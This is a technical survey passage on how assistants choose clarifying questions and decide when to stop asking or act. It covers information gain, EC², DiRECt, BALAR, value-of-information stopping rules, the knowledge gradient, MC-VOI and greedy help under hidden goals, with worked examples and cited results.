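When yes/no questions take equal effort to answer and the answers are noise-free, the question that rules out the most probability also has the largest information gain. But the two scores behave differently as answers come in, because a question's information gain can increase. Among eight equally likely goals, "Is it the first?" is worth 0.54 bits. If only the first and second goals remain, the same question is worth one bit. Information gain is therefore not adaptive submodular, even without noise.

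It can still diminish on average. Krause and Guestrin (2005), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that the information gain of a set of answers is submodular if the answers are independent of one another once the hidden goal is fixed. Under this condition, someone who already knew the goal would learn nothing from one answer that helped to predict another. Let $G$ be the goal, $A$ the answers so far and $X$ the next answer. The expected gain from $X$ is

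$$H(X\mid A)-H(X\mid G).$$

The first term measures how hard the next answer is to predict from the earlier ones, and on average it can't rise as $A$ grows. The second measures how unpredictable the next answer would still be if the assistant knew the goal. Earlier answers don't affect the second term because of the independence condition, so the difference can't rise on average either.

The second term also matters for choosing well. Krause and Guestrin discuss temperature sensors in a building. A rule that uses only the first term tends to put them around the edges, because distant sensors are hard to predict from one another. Part of each sensor's range then lies outside the area of interest.

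The 63% guarantee applies when an assistant must choose a fixed number of questions in advance. If some questions use more of a strict budget than others, the simple greedy rule can fail badly, but Krause and Guestrin's algorithm restores the guarantee. It tries every starting set of three questions that fits the budget and completes each one greedily. Its computation grows with the fifth power of the number of candidate questions, and a faster version halves the guarantee to about 32%.

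Independence can fail for ordinary reasons. Someone in a hurry may say "no" to everything, and someone who misunderstands the purpose of a form may get several answers wrong in the same way. In such cases, an early answer can change how the assistant should interpret a later one.

### When answers are useful only together

Two friends are each equally likely to want to fly on Friday or Saturday, and their choices are independent. An assistant has to decide whether to make one booking or two, so it needs to know whether their days differ. Asking either friend alone leaves the chance of a difference at 50%, a gain of 0 bits. Asking both tells the assistant whether the days differ, a gain of 1 bit.

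A greedy questioner that scores questions by what they reveal about the decision has no reason to ask the first one. If asking carries any penalty, it guesses without asking and is wrong half the time. Krause and Guestrin use the same structure, known in logic as "exclusive or", to show that information gain isn't always submodular. Their independence condition fails because, once we know that the answers differ, either answer determines the other.

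Looking two questions ahead solves this case. With three friends, if the assistant needs to know whether an odd number of them want Friday, the first two answers give no information and it must look three questions ahead. The problem can also occur when the odds aren't even. If each of two friends prefers Friday with probability 60%, the first answer gives 0.03 bits and the second gives 0.97, so a greedy assistant would start with almost any other relevant question instead.

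The assistant could instead try to learn both friends' days, regardless of how it will use them. Each answer then gives a full bit of information. But an assistant that values every fact equally can waste questions on facts that don't matter. Golovin and colleagues give an example with $n$ equally likely possibilities, where the assistant only needs to know whether the last one is true. Each available question asks about a single possibility. Asking about the last one would be enough, but generalized binary search gives every question the same score, so it may work through the list from the beginning and ask about $n/2$ questions on average.

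Scoring only what matters would solve that problem, but Golovin and colleagues constructed another in which it fails. In a concrete version, a person wants one of the 1,024 files in an archive. Ten catalogue questions each divide the files in half, and together they identify any file. However, the catalogue's answers are equally likely to be all correct or all reversed, and a separate question reveals which. The assistant can also ask whether the person wants one particular file, and that answer is always reliable.

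The sensible plan is to ask whether the catalogue is reversed and then ask the ten catalogue questions, which takes 11 questions in total. A greedy questioner won't do this, because knowing whether the catalogue is reversed doesn't immediately narrow down which file the person wants, and a catalogue answer on its own is equally likely to mean its opposite. Only the single-file questions immediately rule anything out, so the greedy questioner checks files one by one and needs about 512 questions on average.

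Scoring questions by decision value instead of information doesn't help, because the proof covers every greedy rule that scores a question only by how it would change the probabilities of the things that matter. Under any such rule, the cost relative to the best plan can grow at least in proportion to $n/\log n$.

### A better score for the same greedy rule

Golovin and colleagues kept the one-step rule and replaced the score. Their algorithm, EC² (for "equivalence class edge cutting"), lists every complete possibility, such as a particular file together with a reversed catalogue, and groups those that call for the same decision. It then draws a line, or edge, between every two possibilities in different groups, with a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one end. The assistant asks the question with the largest expected weight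 of newly cut edges per unit of cost. It can stop when no edges are left, because all the remaining possibilities call for the same decision.

The two friends have four possible pairs of days. Two pairs call for one booking and two call for separate bookings, so there are four edges between them. The first answer cuts three edges and the second cuts the last, so returns diminish even though the first answer gives 0 bits about the decision and the second gives 1. The starting scores in the archive are as follows.

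| Question | Information about the file | Expected share of edges cut |
|---|---|---|
| Is the catalogue reversed? | 0 bits | 75% |
| Any catalogue question | 0 bits | 75% |
| Does the person want this particular file? | 0.01 bits | 0.3% |

EC² therefore asks about the catalogue and finishes in 11 questions. It may ask a catalogue question before it learns about the reversal, but this adds no questions, because the answer still halves the combinations of file and catalogue. EC² handles the case with one relevant possibility just as well, because every edge there connects to that possibility and asking about it cuts them all.

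The score works because the weight of the cut edges is adaptive submodular. The 2010 paper derives a bound of $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the best expected cost, where $p_{\min}$ now refers to the least likely complete possibility. This bound also relies on the theorem with the faulty proof. The edge score meets the conditions of Al-Thani and colleagues' newer theorem, which gives

$$4\Big(1+2\ln\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big).$$

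For the archive, with its 2,048 equally likely combinations, that factor is 65. Greedy information gain asks about 47 times as many questions as the best plan, which is below that bound, so the guarantee alone wouldn't be a reason to prefer EC² at this size. It would be on longer lists, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

### What wrong answers do

If a person's mistakes are random each time, the assistant can repeat a question and take the majority answer. If someone answers wrongly 20% of the time, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 10% of the time. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) studies the harder case of persistent noise, in which repeating a question always gets the same answer, as may well happen when a person has misunderstood it.

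EC² can handle persistent noise by treating each pattern of mistakes as a separate possibility. Suppose there are eight goals and twenty questions, and exactly one answer will be wrong. Each goal has twenty noisy copies, so there are 160 possibilities in eight groups. If every pair of goals differs in at least three answers, the full set of answers still identifies the goal. But the bound gets worse as the number of possibilities grows. If any combination of the twenty answers could be wrong, each goal has more than a million copies.

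Even a complete set of answers often leaves some doubt. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that no policy can then cut every edge. Golovin and colleagues get around this by grouping sets of answers by the decision they would support. The assistant stops when it knows which decision it would make with all the answers, though that decision may still be wrong.

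For greedy information gain, Chattopadhyay and colleagues extend their bound to random errors. If each answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the greedy questioner needs on average at most

$$\frac{H}{h(\tfrac12+\delta)-h(\varepsilon)}$$

questions to make an accurate prediction. The table gives this limit as a multiple of the entropy $H$, for the most uneven split the assistant ever has to accept.

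| Most uneven split | No wrong answers | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 70–30 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 80–20 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 90–10 | 2.1 | 5.5 | no limit |

Noise is most harmful when the available questions are already poor. In the bottom right-hand cell, the less common answer comes up one time in ten, and errors alone could explain that rate.

*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy information gain can be nearly optimal even under persistent noise, provided the process that adds noise to the answers meets a "separability" condition. The paper also identifies problems where separability is too low and the greedy policy fails to select informative questions.

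Golovin and colleagues used a noisy simulation to compare several rules for choosing questions. Each question offered a person a pair of lotteries, and the aim was to find out which of four economic theories described the person's choices. Across 1,000 simulated cases, generalized binary search and one-step value of information did significantly worse than asking at random. Information gain did better than random questions, and a fast approximation to EC² did better than information gain. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation.

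Errors that several sources share can create synergy like that in the archive. A source that reveals only a newspaper's bias is useless alone but valuable to someone who reads the newspaper. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Dynamic Information Acquisition from Multiple Sources*, studied sources of this kind whose signals follow a normal distribution. They found that one-step choice is optimal from the start in some classes of problem, and that it generically becomes optimal after enough periods because the sources come to look approximately independent as evidence accumulates. This eventual optimality is of little use to an assistant that can ask only a few questions.

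### Learning only what the decision needs

EC² requires each possibility to have a single right decision, but often several would do. Suppose someone wants to fly on a particular day, and the assistant knows only that it is Friday, Saturday or Sunday. One ticket is valid on Friday and Saturday, and another at the same price is valid on Saturday and Sunday. The assistant can choose a suitable ticket by asking only "Is it Sunday?" If it insisted on learning the exact day, it might need a second question.

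Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, designed an algorithm called DiRECt for such cases. The assistant looks for the cheapest way to reach a decision that is within a chosen tolerance of the best one it could make with all the answers. DiRECt builds a separate EC² graph for each decision. Each graph separates the possibilities for which that decision is good enough from the rest. If $f_i$ is the share of edge weight cut in graph $i$, the combined score is

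$$1-\prod_i(1-f_i).$$

The product becomes zero and the score reaches 1 as soon as any one graph has no edges left. At that point the assistant knows a good enough decision. A greedy assistant can therefore concentrate on whichever graph the answers make easiest to clear of edges.

Chen and colleagues prove that the combined score is adaptive submodular. Combining scores this way doesn't preserve the property in general, so the proof relies on the structure of EC². Their original bound is $2r\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the best cost, where $r$ is the number of graphs. Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem changes this to $4(1+2r\ln(1/p_{\min}))$. Decisions that never suit the same possibility can share a graph, which reduces $r$. In one of the paper's illustrations, six decisions need only three graphs.

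One of the paper's experiments used film ratings from 943 people. The assistant showed a person pairs of films and asked which they preferred, to find a suitable group of films to recommend. DiRECt needed fewer questions than one-step value of information. An older method, HEC, needed even fewer, but when each film belonged to five groups, it couldn't choose any question within an hour. DiRECt also clearly beat one-step value of information at choosing a conservation strategy for whooping cranes, where one test result could be wrong.

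In another experiment, where a robot arm located a button by touch before pressing it, one-step value of information did about as well as DiRECt. Chen and colleagues say this was probably because a few touches were enough to solve the problem.

### Questions written by language models

A language model can write questions, but an assistant needs probabilities to score them. In *BALAR*, the model describes the uncertainty as a set of "dimensions" with a few possible values each. For a patient with headaches, one dimension might be whether blood vessels are involved, and another whether the pain is episodic, chronic or acute. The model labels each value, and each possible answer given that value, as likely, neutral or unlikely. Ordinary code turns the labels into probabilities, picks the unasked question with the largest information gain, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after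 the answer. If the remaining questions seem unable to resolve the uncertainty in time, the model adds a new dimension and writes questions about it.

If answers are independent once the values of all the dimensions are fixed, the method is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the gain from the best fixed set of questions. The guarantee holds because earlier answers can't, on average, make a later question more informative, although a particular answer may. It doesn't extend to the best adaptive plan, which can benefit from the cases where a later question becomes more informative.

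The guarantee also covers only information about the problem as modeled. An assistant could learn almost everything about the dimensions it chose and still give the wrong diagnosis because it left out an important one. Adding a dimension changes both the hidden state and the list of questions, and the 63% result doesn't apply across that change.

The experiments used detective cases, situation puzzles and medical diagnoses, with another language model playing the people being questioned. Each method could ask up to 25 questions. With a 32-billion-parameter model, BALAR scored 14.6%, 38.5% and 30.5% higher, in relative terms, than the best competing method on each task. On the medical cases, it reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for a model that saw all the patient's information.

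Two of the methods compared with BALAR on the detective cases and puzzles search more deeply. Tree of Thoughts explores several lines of reasoning, and Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates possible future exchanges before choosing a question. BALAR beat both in three of four combinations of task and model, all but the puzzles with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that a one-step questioner with an explicit belief can beat deeper search without one. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the methods also differ in how they represent uncertainty, write questions and use the answers.

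The main results use BALAR's best settings for each task. When the researchers chose the settings on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, BALAR still led in four of six comparisons, even though its competitors kept settings chosen on the full data.

A separate test on 140 medical cases changed only how the system chose from its list of questions. Accuracy was 67.9% with information gain, 61.4% when the language model picked the question, and 52.1% with random choice. Preventing the system from adding dimensions reduced accuracy to 58.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so information gain's lead over random choice is fairly clear, but its lead over the model's own choice could be chance.

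The researchers also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to ask medical questions without running the full method. Before this training, its questions allowed a separate model to reach 67.5% accuracy. Training it to imitate BALAR's questions raised this to 72.9%, and further training that rewarded each question for the information it immediately gained raised it to 75.6%.

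## When is it right to stop asking once the next question does not pay?

An assistant that can choose good questions still has to decide when to stop asking them. The agents in *Value of Information* and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* follow versions of the one-step rule, which is to ask another question if the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise act. On some tasks, planning further ahead can't improve on this rule, but on others an agent following it never asks a first question, even though the benefit of asking a few would easily outweigh the burden.

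### Acting, asking and leaving alone

Suppose an assistant has drafted an email and must decide whether to send it. Sending is worth 1 point if the person wants it sent and −4 if not, and leaving it unsent is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the person wants it sent, the expected value of sending is $p-4(1-p)=5p-4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.80.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derives such thresholds from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting and the person wanting the action or not. Let $b$ be what acting gains, compared with doing nothing, when the person wants the action, and $h$ the harm it does when they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when

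$$p>\frac{h}{h+b}.$$

Asking is a third option. Suppose the person always answers correctly and the interruption subtracts 0.1 points. Asking is then worth $p-0.1$, because the assistant sends the draft only after a "yes". It should leave the draft alone if $p$ is below 10%, send it without asking if $p$ is above 97.5%, and ask in between. If the person is concentrating on something else and the interruption subtracts 0.5 points, the assistant should ask only when $p$ is between 50% and 87.5%. If the interruption subtracts 0.8 points or more, asking is never the best option.

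Horvitz used two thresholds of this kind in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that someone reading a message wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the most relevant week instead, because a vaguer guess does less harm when it is wrong.

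The thresholds should also change with the situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower on a large screen, where the window does less harm, and for a person in a hurry, who loses more if help doesn't come. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz describes the design but doesn't test whether it serves people better than other rules would.

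This scheme gives asking a single value, which assumes that one exchange is enough. If answers are unreliable, the assistant may need several, and the value of the first question depends on what the assistant would do after hearing the answer.

### When one step is enough

The one-step rule is exactly optimal in a class of optimal stopping problems that Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, called the monotone case. A problem is monotone if, once the rule requires stopping, it would also require stopping at every later stage, whatever the later observations were.

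Their example is a search in which each observation carries a penalty and the searcher keeps the best one found. Suppose an assistant is looking for a hotel. Each offer is worth between 0 and 100 points to the person, with all values equally likely, and each search carries a 2-point penalty. If the best offer so far is worth $a$, one more search improves it by $(100-a)^2/200$ on average. That equals the penalty when $a=80$, so the assistant stops at the first offer worth 80 or more. On average, it searches five times and accepts an offer worth 90, for a net gain of 80.

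This problem is monotone because the best offer in hand never gets worse, so the expected improvement from another search cannot rise, while the cost stays the same. The rule would remain optimal if each search cost more than the last, but it could fail if searches became cheaper.

To see why the rule is optimal, suppose it calls for stopping now and at most ten searches remain. Because the problem is monotone, the rule would also call for stopping at every later stage. With one search left, the only options are to stop or to search once and then stop. The rule compares exactly these, so stopping is right. With two left, searching would lead to a stage where stopping is right, so the assistant again needs to compare only those two options. The same reasoning applies with three searches left, and so on up to ten, so the assistant should stop now.

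This backward argument starts from the last step, so it doesn't work when the number of steps is unlimited. Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* includes roughly this counterexample. Someone faces a loss of slightly less than 1 and can either accept it or flip a coin, as many times as they like. Heads cancels the loss and tails slightly more than doubles it. One more flip is always slightly worse on average than stopping, so the one-step rule accepts the loss, but flipping until heads comes up would reduce it to zero with certainty. The rule is still optimal for monotone problems without a deadline if adding a long enough deadline would make almost no difference to the best achievable result. The coin game doesn't meet this condition because the possible losses grow without limit.

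Outside the monotone case, the rule can err only by stopping too early. When it recommends another observation, at least one plan that continues is better than stopping, so continuing is right. An assistant that follows the rule won't ask questions that aren't worth asking, as long as it has the right probabilities and correctly estimates the burden of each question, but it may ask far too few.

### How the rule fails on the draft

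Suppose the assistant can't reach the person who wanted the email, but it can ask their colleagues. Each colleague is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The assistant starts with a belief of 50% and loses 0.02 points for each question it asks.

One "yes" raises the belief to 70%, and one "no" lowers it to 30%. Neither reaches the 80% needed to send, so the assistant would leave the draft unsent whatever the colleague said, and a single answer has no value. Unlike answers that are informative only in combination, this one does carry about 0.12 bits of information by itself, but not enough to change the decision.

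Two "yes" answers raise the belief to 84%. Both colleagues say "yes" and are right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245, and both say "yes" and are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045. If the assistant sends the draft only in those cases, the expected value is

$$0.245\times1-0.045\times4=0.065.$$

The assistant needs the second answer only if the first is "yes", which happens half the time, so the plan costs 0.03 on average and leaves a net gain of 0.035. Under the one-step rule, the assistant never asks the first question, because that answer is worth 0 on its own and asking costs 0.02.

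The problem isn't monotone because the rule's recommendation can change from stopping to asking. At a belief of 50% it recommends stopping, but at 70% another answer is worth 0.13, so it recommends asking. A single answer can change the decision only if the belief is between about 63% and 90%. Outside that range, the rule recommends stopping however small the penalty for asking.

The two-question plan is still far from the best. If there are enough colleagues, the assistant should keep asking until "yes" leads by five answers or "no" leads by three. That takes about nine questions on average and earns a net 0.25 points. An assistant that knew from the start what the person wanted would earn 0.5 points.

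### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The table shows what the colleagues' answers are worth, before costs, if the assistant commits to a fixed number of them.

| Answers | Total value | Added by the last answer | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.118 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
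| 6 | 0.231 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.330 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

The total value of information starts flat, rises steeply and then levels off. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, call this shape the S-curve. Economists call the flat start a "nonconcavity" because a function with diminishing returns throughout is concave.

Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If the information is useful at all, it must therefore have increasing returns over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, explain and extend the theorem. The theorem requires the probabilities of the possible signals to change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. The best action must also change smoothly, starting from one action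 that is best whatever the signal.

Under these conditions, a weak signal moves the decision only slightly from the action that was already best. The reward barely changes near that action, and the signal gives only slight reason to move. The gain is the product of these two small effects, so a signal one-tenth as strong is typically worth about one-hundredth as much.

With only two actions, the flat start is even more pronounced, because a weak signal doesn't change the action. A single colleague's answer about the draft is worth nothing unless the colleague is right more than 80% of the time. At 90% it is worth 0.25, and at 100%, 0.5.

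Chade and Schlee also show how the result can fail. If the assistant is undecided between two actions, even weak evidence can settle the choice. Here it is undecided at a belief of exactly 80%, where an answer that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.016. The result also fails if a little information means a small chance of learning the truth for certain. If a colleague has a 10% chance of knowing what the person wants, and otherwise says nothing, asking is worth 0.05, and doubling that chance doubles the value.

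Measuring information by the number of independent observations doesn't guarantee diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee construct a problem with normally distributed observations in which every additional observation is worth more than the one before. This can happen only if rewards have no upper limit. They report a proof by Moscarini and Smith that returns eventually diminish if the numbers of states and actions are finite, as they are for the draft.

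Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the flat start in the value of information depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer measures information by how far it is expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected fall in entropy, and assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful signal of each size. The value of information is then concave, and even the first small amount is worth something.

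The proof mixes signals. Suppose one signal provides 0.2 bits and another provides 0.6. Choosing between them by coin flip provides 0.4 bits on average and gives the average of their values. The best 0.4-bit signal must be worth at least that much, as concavity requires.

For the draft, one colleague's answer gives 0.12 bits of information and is worth nothing. A 12% chance of a conclusive answer also gives 0.12 bits, but it is worth 0.06, three times the penalty for asking. The one-step rule would therefore work if the assistant could replace several vague answers with one chance at a conclusive one.

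Often it can't, because it has to take the answers people can give. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the signal is the least useful one of its size. In that case, if the number of worthwhile actions is finite, small amounts of information are worth nothing for almost all starting beliefs. An assistant with a fixed list of questions is between these two extremes, so it has to check whether its own questions have a flat start.

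### Spreading a fixed number of measurements

When returns increase, an assistant can also do better by concentrating its questions than by spreading them out. Suppose it has ten unrelated drafts like the one above and can ask ten questions in total. Asking one question about each draft is worth nothing, while asking five about each of two drafts is worth 0.41 in total.

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found the same effect when the aim is to pick the best of several options after a limited number of noisy measurements. With many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the measurements evenly. They also showed that the value of information in these problems is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each option has had enough measurements.

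The greedy policy for such problems is the knowledge gradient. Let $\theta_x$ be the current estimate of how good option $x$ is, and $\theta'$ the estimates after one more measurement. The policy measures the option with the largest

$$\nu_x=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y}\theta'_y-\max_{y}\theta_y\;\Big|\;\text{measure }x\Big].$$

This is the one-step value of information, but the number of measurements is fixed in advance, so the policy can't stop too early, although it can still measure the wrong options.

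*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) sets out when the policy is optimal for measurements with normally distributed errors. It is optimal by definition when one measurement is left, and optimal for any number of measurements when there are only two options. With more options, it is certain to find the best one as the number of measurements grows without limit. The result for two options doesn't help with the draft, even though the assistant there has only two actions, because the assistant must also decide whether each answer is worth the burden of asking.

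For any finite number of measurements above one, Wang and Powell show that the policy achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if the problem is adaptive submodular. But they prove that this condition always fails when measurements are noisy and beliefs about the options are independent and normal. For example, a disappointing result for the leading option can bring it level with a rival, which makes measuring the rival more likely to change the choice.

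They also derive a guarantee that requires diminishing returns only on average, over all the results that a fixed set of measurements could produce. They show that this weaker condition holds when there are two options, and for larger problems under further conditions. In their experiments, the knowledge gradient matched or clearly beat other policies, especially in the early rounds, though no policy was best on every class of problem.

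### Valuing several answers at once

The one-step rule errs only by stopping too early, so an assistant can wait to plan further ahead until the rule would have it stop. Ferguson describes a procedure that follows the one-step rule until that point, then looks two steps ahead before deciding whether to stop. If looking two steps ahead also favours stopping, it can look three steps ahead. For the draft, looking two steps ahead is enough to make the assistant ask.

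A method that takes less computation is to value a block of observations as if it were a single observation. Two answers about the draft cost at most 0.04 and are worth 0.065, so the block is worth asking for even though the first answer alone is not. Powell and Ryzhov's KG(*) policy applies the same idea to the knowledge gradient. It scores each option by the highest average value per measurement that can be reached by measuring it several times in a row. In the table above, that average peaks at five answers.

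Considering only fixed blocks of observations can also lead to stopping too early. In another of Ferguson's examples, someone estimates the rate of a rare event. One observation on its own is worth 99% of its cost, no fixed block is worth its cost, and a two-step lookahead rule also stops. But the first observation will occasionally include an event, which makes the rate much less certain and further observations more valuable. The first observation is worth its cost once a rule accounts for the option of taking 40 more after seeing it.

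Heckerman and colleagues use the statistics of large samples to avoid examining every possible sequence of answers. In the draft example, each "yes" adds 0.85 to the logarithm of the odds that the person wants it sent, and each "no" subtracts 0.85. The assistant sends the draft if the result exceeds 1.39. Twenty answers have about a million possible sequences, but the total of the added and subtracted amounts approximately follows a normal distribution. The assistant can use that distribution to estimate in a few lines of arithmetic that 20 answers are worth 0.45, compared with the exact figure of 0.44.

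Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, object that such shortcuts depend on independence assumptions that many real tasks violate. Their method, MC-VOI, estimates the value of continuing by simulating complete runs of future answers. At the end of each run, it draws a "true" state from the final belief and uses that state to score the result of stopping at each point in the run. After many runs, it works backwards from the end to estimate whether stopping or continuing is better at each point.

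Each simulated run provides evidence about every possible stopping point, because the assistant only chooses between continuing and stopping. General-purpose planners explore many more combinations of actions and rarely reach the later answers on long problems. Drawing the true state at the end of the run also reduces the influence of early beliefs, which may be confident but wrong.

Kamar and Horvitz tested the method on Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. The system could either collect another vote or stop and choose one of six classes or "undecidable". It earned $1 for matching the eventual consensus, which required agreement from at least 80% of the voters. The test used 44,350 recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies, at costs between 0.01 cents and 1 cent per vote.

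The prediction model was about 88% accurate without any votes and 97.7% accurate with all of them. The average galaxy had 44 votes, which cost less than half a cent in total at 0.01 cents each, while the improvement in accuracy was worth nearly 10 cents. Yet methods that considered only the next vote did exactly as well as collecting none, because no single vote was informative enough to change the prediction.

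Looking a moderate distance ahead didn't solve the problem. At 0.01 cents per vote, planners that looked 11 or 16 votes ahead did worse than MC-VOI, as did two standard planners that sample possible futures, even with more computing time. They stopped too early on many galaxies. MC-VOI was as accurate as collecting every vote while using only 54% of the voters.

A second experiment simulated a system that had to recognise which of ten people was in front of a camera. Its guesses were right 10% of the time at first and became steadily more reliable over as many as 100 images. MC-VOI's lead over the two sampling planners grew as the penalty for each image rose and as the sequence got longer. Kamar and Horvitz designed this task to have increasing returns, so it shows how the methods behave under such conditions but not how common those conditions are. The galaxy votes are stronger evidence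 that the problem occurs in practice, because they came from real volunteers.

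## When can an assistant act on its best guess of what someone wants?

An assistant that watches someone work may not need to ask questions, because everything the person does is evidence about their goal. If a wrong guess does no harm, the assistant can offer help with whatever goal seems likely and learn from the response. Fern and colleagues found conditions under which such an assistant makes very few wrong offers, however long the task lasts. They also showed that the best possible help can be extremely hard to work out.

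### Why optimal help is hard to compute

In a hidden-goal Markov decision process, the assistant sees everything except the goal. The model includes the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action they might take in a given state with a given goal. That policy may be a poor one. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Without knowing it, the assistant faces one such problem for each possible goal and can't see which one it is in.

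Deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given expected reward in a given number of turns is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof turns a logical game into an assistance problem. The game uses a formula of several clauses, each of which is true under some settings of a list of true/false variables. The person secretly picks one clause at random as the goal. The person and the assistant then take turns setting variables, with the person flipping a coin and the assistant choosing. The assistant earns a point if the hidden clause is true at the end. It can be certain of the point only if it can make every clause true however the coins land, and deciding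 whether it has such a strategy is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

The person in this construction is very unusual. Most people take steps towards what they want, but nothing this person does gives any clue to the goal until it is too late to help.

### Help that a person can take or leave

Fern and colleagues therefore defined a narrower "helper-action" model. For each action the person can take, the assistant has a matching offer, such as opening a door that the person may be about to open. In each state, some of the person's actions are acceptable for their goal, meaning that they are about equally good ways to proceed. The model has three conditions:

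1. The person is competent alone, and takes only acceptable actions.
2. The person accepts useful help. If the offered action is acceptable, they take it, and this earns one point.
3. The person loses nothing from useless help. They ignore the offer and do something acceptable instead, with no penalty and no effect on what happens later.

In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli give the example of a program that suggests folders for saving a file. A good suggestion saves a few clicks, and a bad one does no harm. They say their results cover only unobtrusive help to a competent person.

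An assistant that knew the goal would earn a point on every turn, so regret in this model is the number of rejected offers. Finding the policy with the least regret is still PSPACE-complete when actions have random effects. However, a simple greedy rule is guaranteed to have little regret.

### Why there can't be many wrong offers

The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. It then offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of those goals, weighted by their original probabilities:

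$$\arg\max_a\sum_{g\in C\cap G(s,a)}p(g).$$

Here $p(g)$ is the prior probability of goal $g$, $C$ is the set of goals still possible, and $G(s,a)$ is the set of goals for which action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. This rule uses less information than Bayes' rule. If an action is likely under one goal and merely possible under another, both goals stay in $C$ with their original weights.

Suppose the remaining goals have total prior probability $M$. The assistant offers action $h$, but the person rejects it and does $a$ instead. The true goal must make $a$ acceptable and $h$ unacceptable, since the person would have taken an acceptable offer. There are two possibilities.

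- If the goals that suit $h$ make up at least half of $M$, the rejection rules them all out, so at most half of $M$ remains.
- If they make up less than half, the goals that suit $a$ can't have more weight, because the assistant would then have offered $a$. Again, less than half of $M$ remains.

Each rejection therefore at least halves the remaining probability, and accepted offers can never increase it. After $n$ rejections, at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The true goal $g$ is still on the list, so $p(g)\le2^{-n}$, which means that $n\le\log_2(1/p(g))$. Averaging over the goals gives

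$$\mathbb{E}[n]\le\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{p(g)}=H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the goal. The proof doesn't need diminishing returns. It works because a wrong offer costs only one point and rules out at least half of what the assistant thought possible.

Suppose someone wants to open one of four folders, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, so the person rejects at most 1.75 offers on average, and never more than three. The assistant would therefore average at least 98.25 points out of 100 on a task with 100 steps, but the same limit guarantees an average of only 1.25 points out of three on a task with three steps.

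The actual number of rejections depends on how the folders are laid out. Suppose the first screen separates A from the other three, the second separates B from C and D, and the third separates C from D. If the assistant highlights one option on each screen and breaks ties in favour of a single folder, someone who wants A rejects no offers, and someone who wants D may reject three. The average is 0.875, half of the entropy limit. No other rule would lower this average, because the two options on every screen are equally likely to be right.

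With $N$ equally likely goals arranged in a balanced tree of such choices, every policy makes $\tfrac12\log_2N$ wrong offers on average. For 1,024 goals, that is five wrong offers. The greedy rule is guaranteed to make no more than ten. Fern and colleagues left open whether anyone can close the gap between the two bounds.

If the assistant has the wrong prior $p'$, the limit on expected rejections rises to

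$$H+\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{p(g)}{p'(g)}.$$

The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An assistant that treats the four folders as equally likely has a limit of 2 instead of 1.75, and that limit holds for every folder, even the least likely. One that reverses the probabilities, giving D 1/2 and A and B 1/8 each, has a limit of 2.625. If an assistant gives zero probability to the folder the person wants, there is no limit.

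The greedy rule is exactly optimal when each goal allows only one acceptable action in each state. The person then does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so an offer can win a point now but can't affect later states or what the assistant learns. If several actions are acceptable, an offer can steer the person towards one of them, and a planner may choose the one that leads to a state where the person is easier to help. Minimizing the worst-case number of rejections is then NP-complete, even if actions have predictable effects and only a few are acceptable at a time. The entropy limit still applies to the greedy rule in these cases.

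### Experiments with doors, recipes and folders

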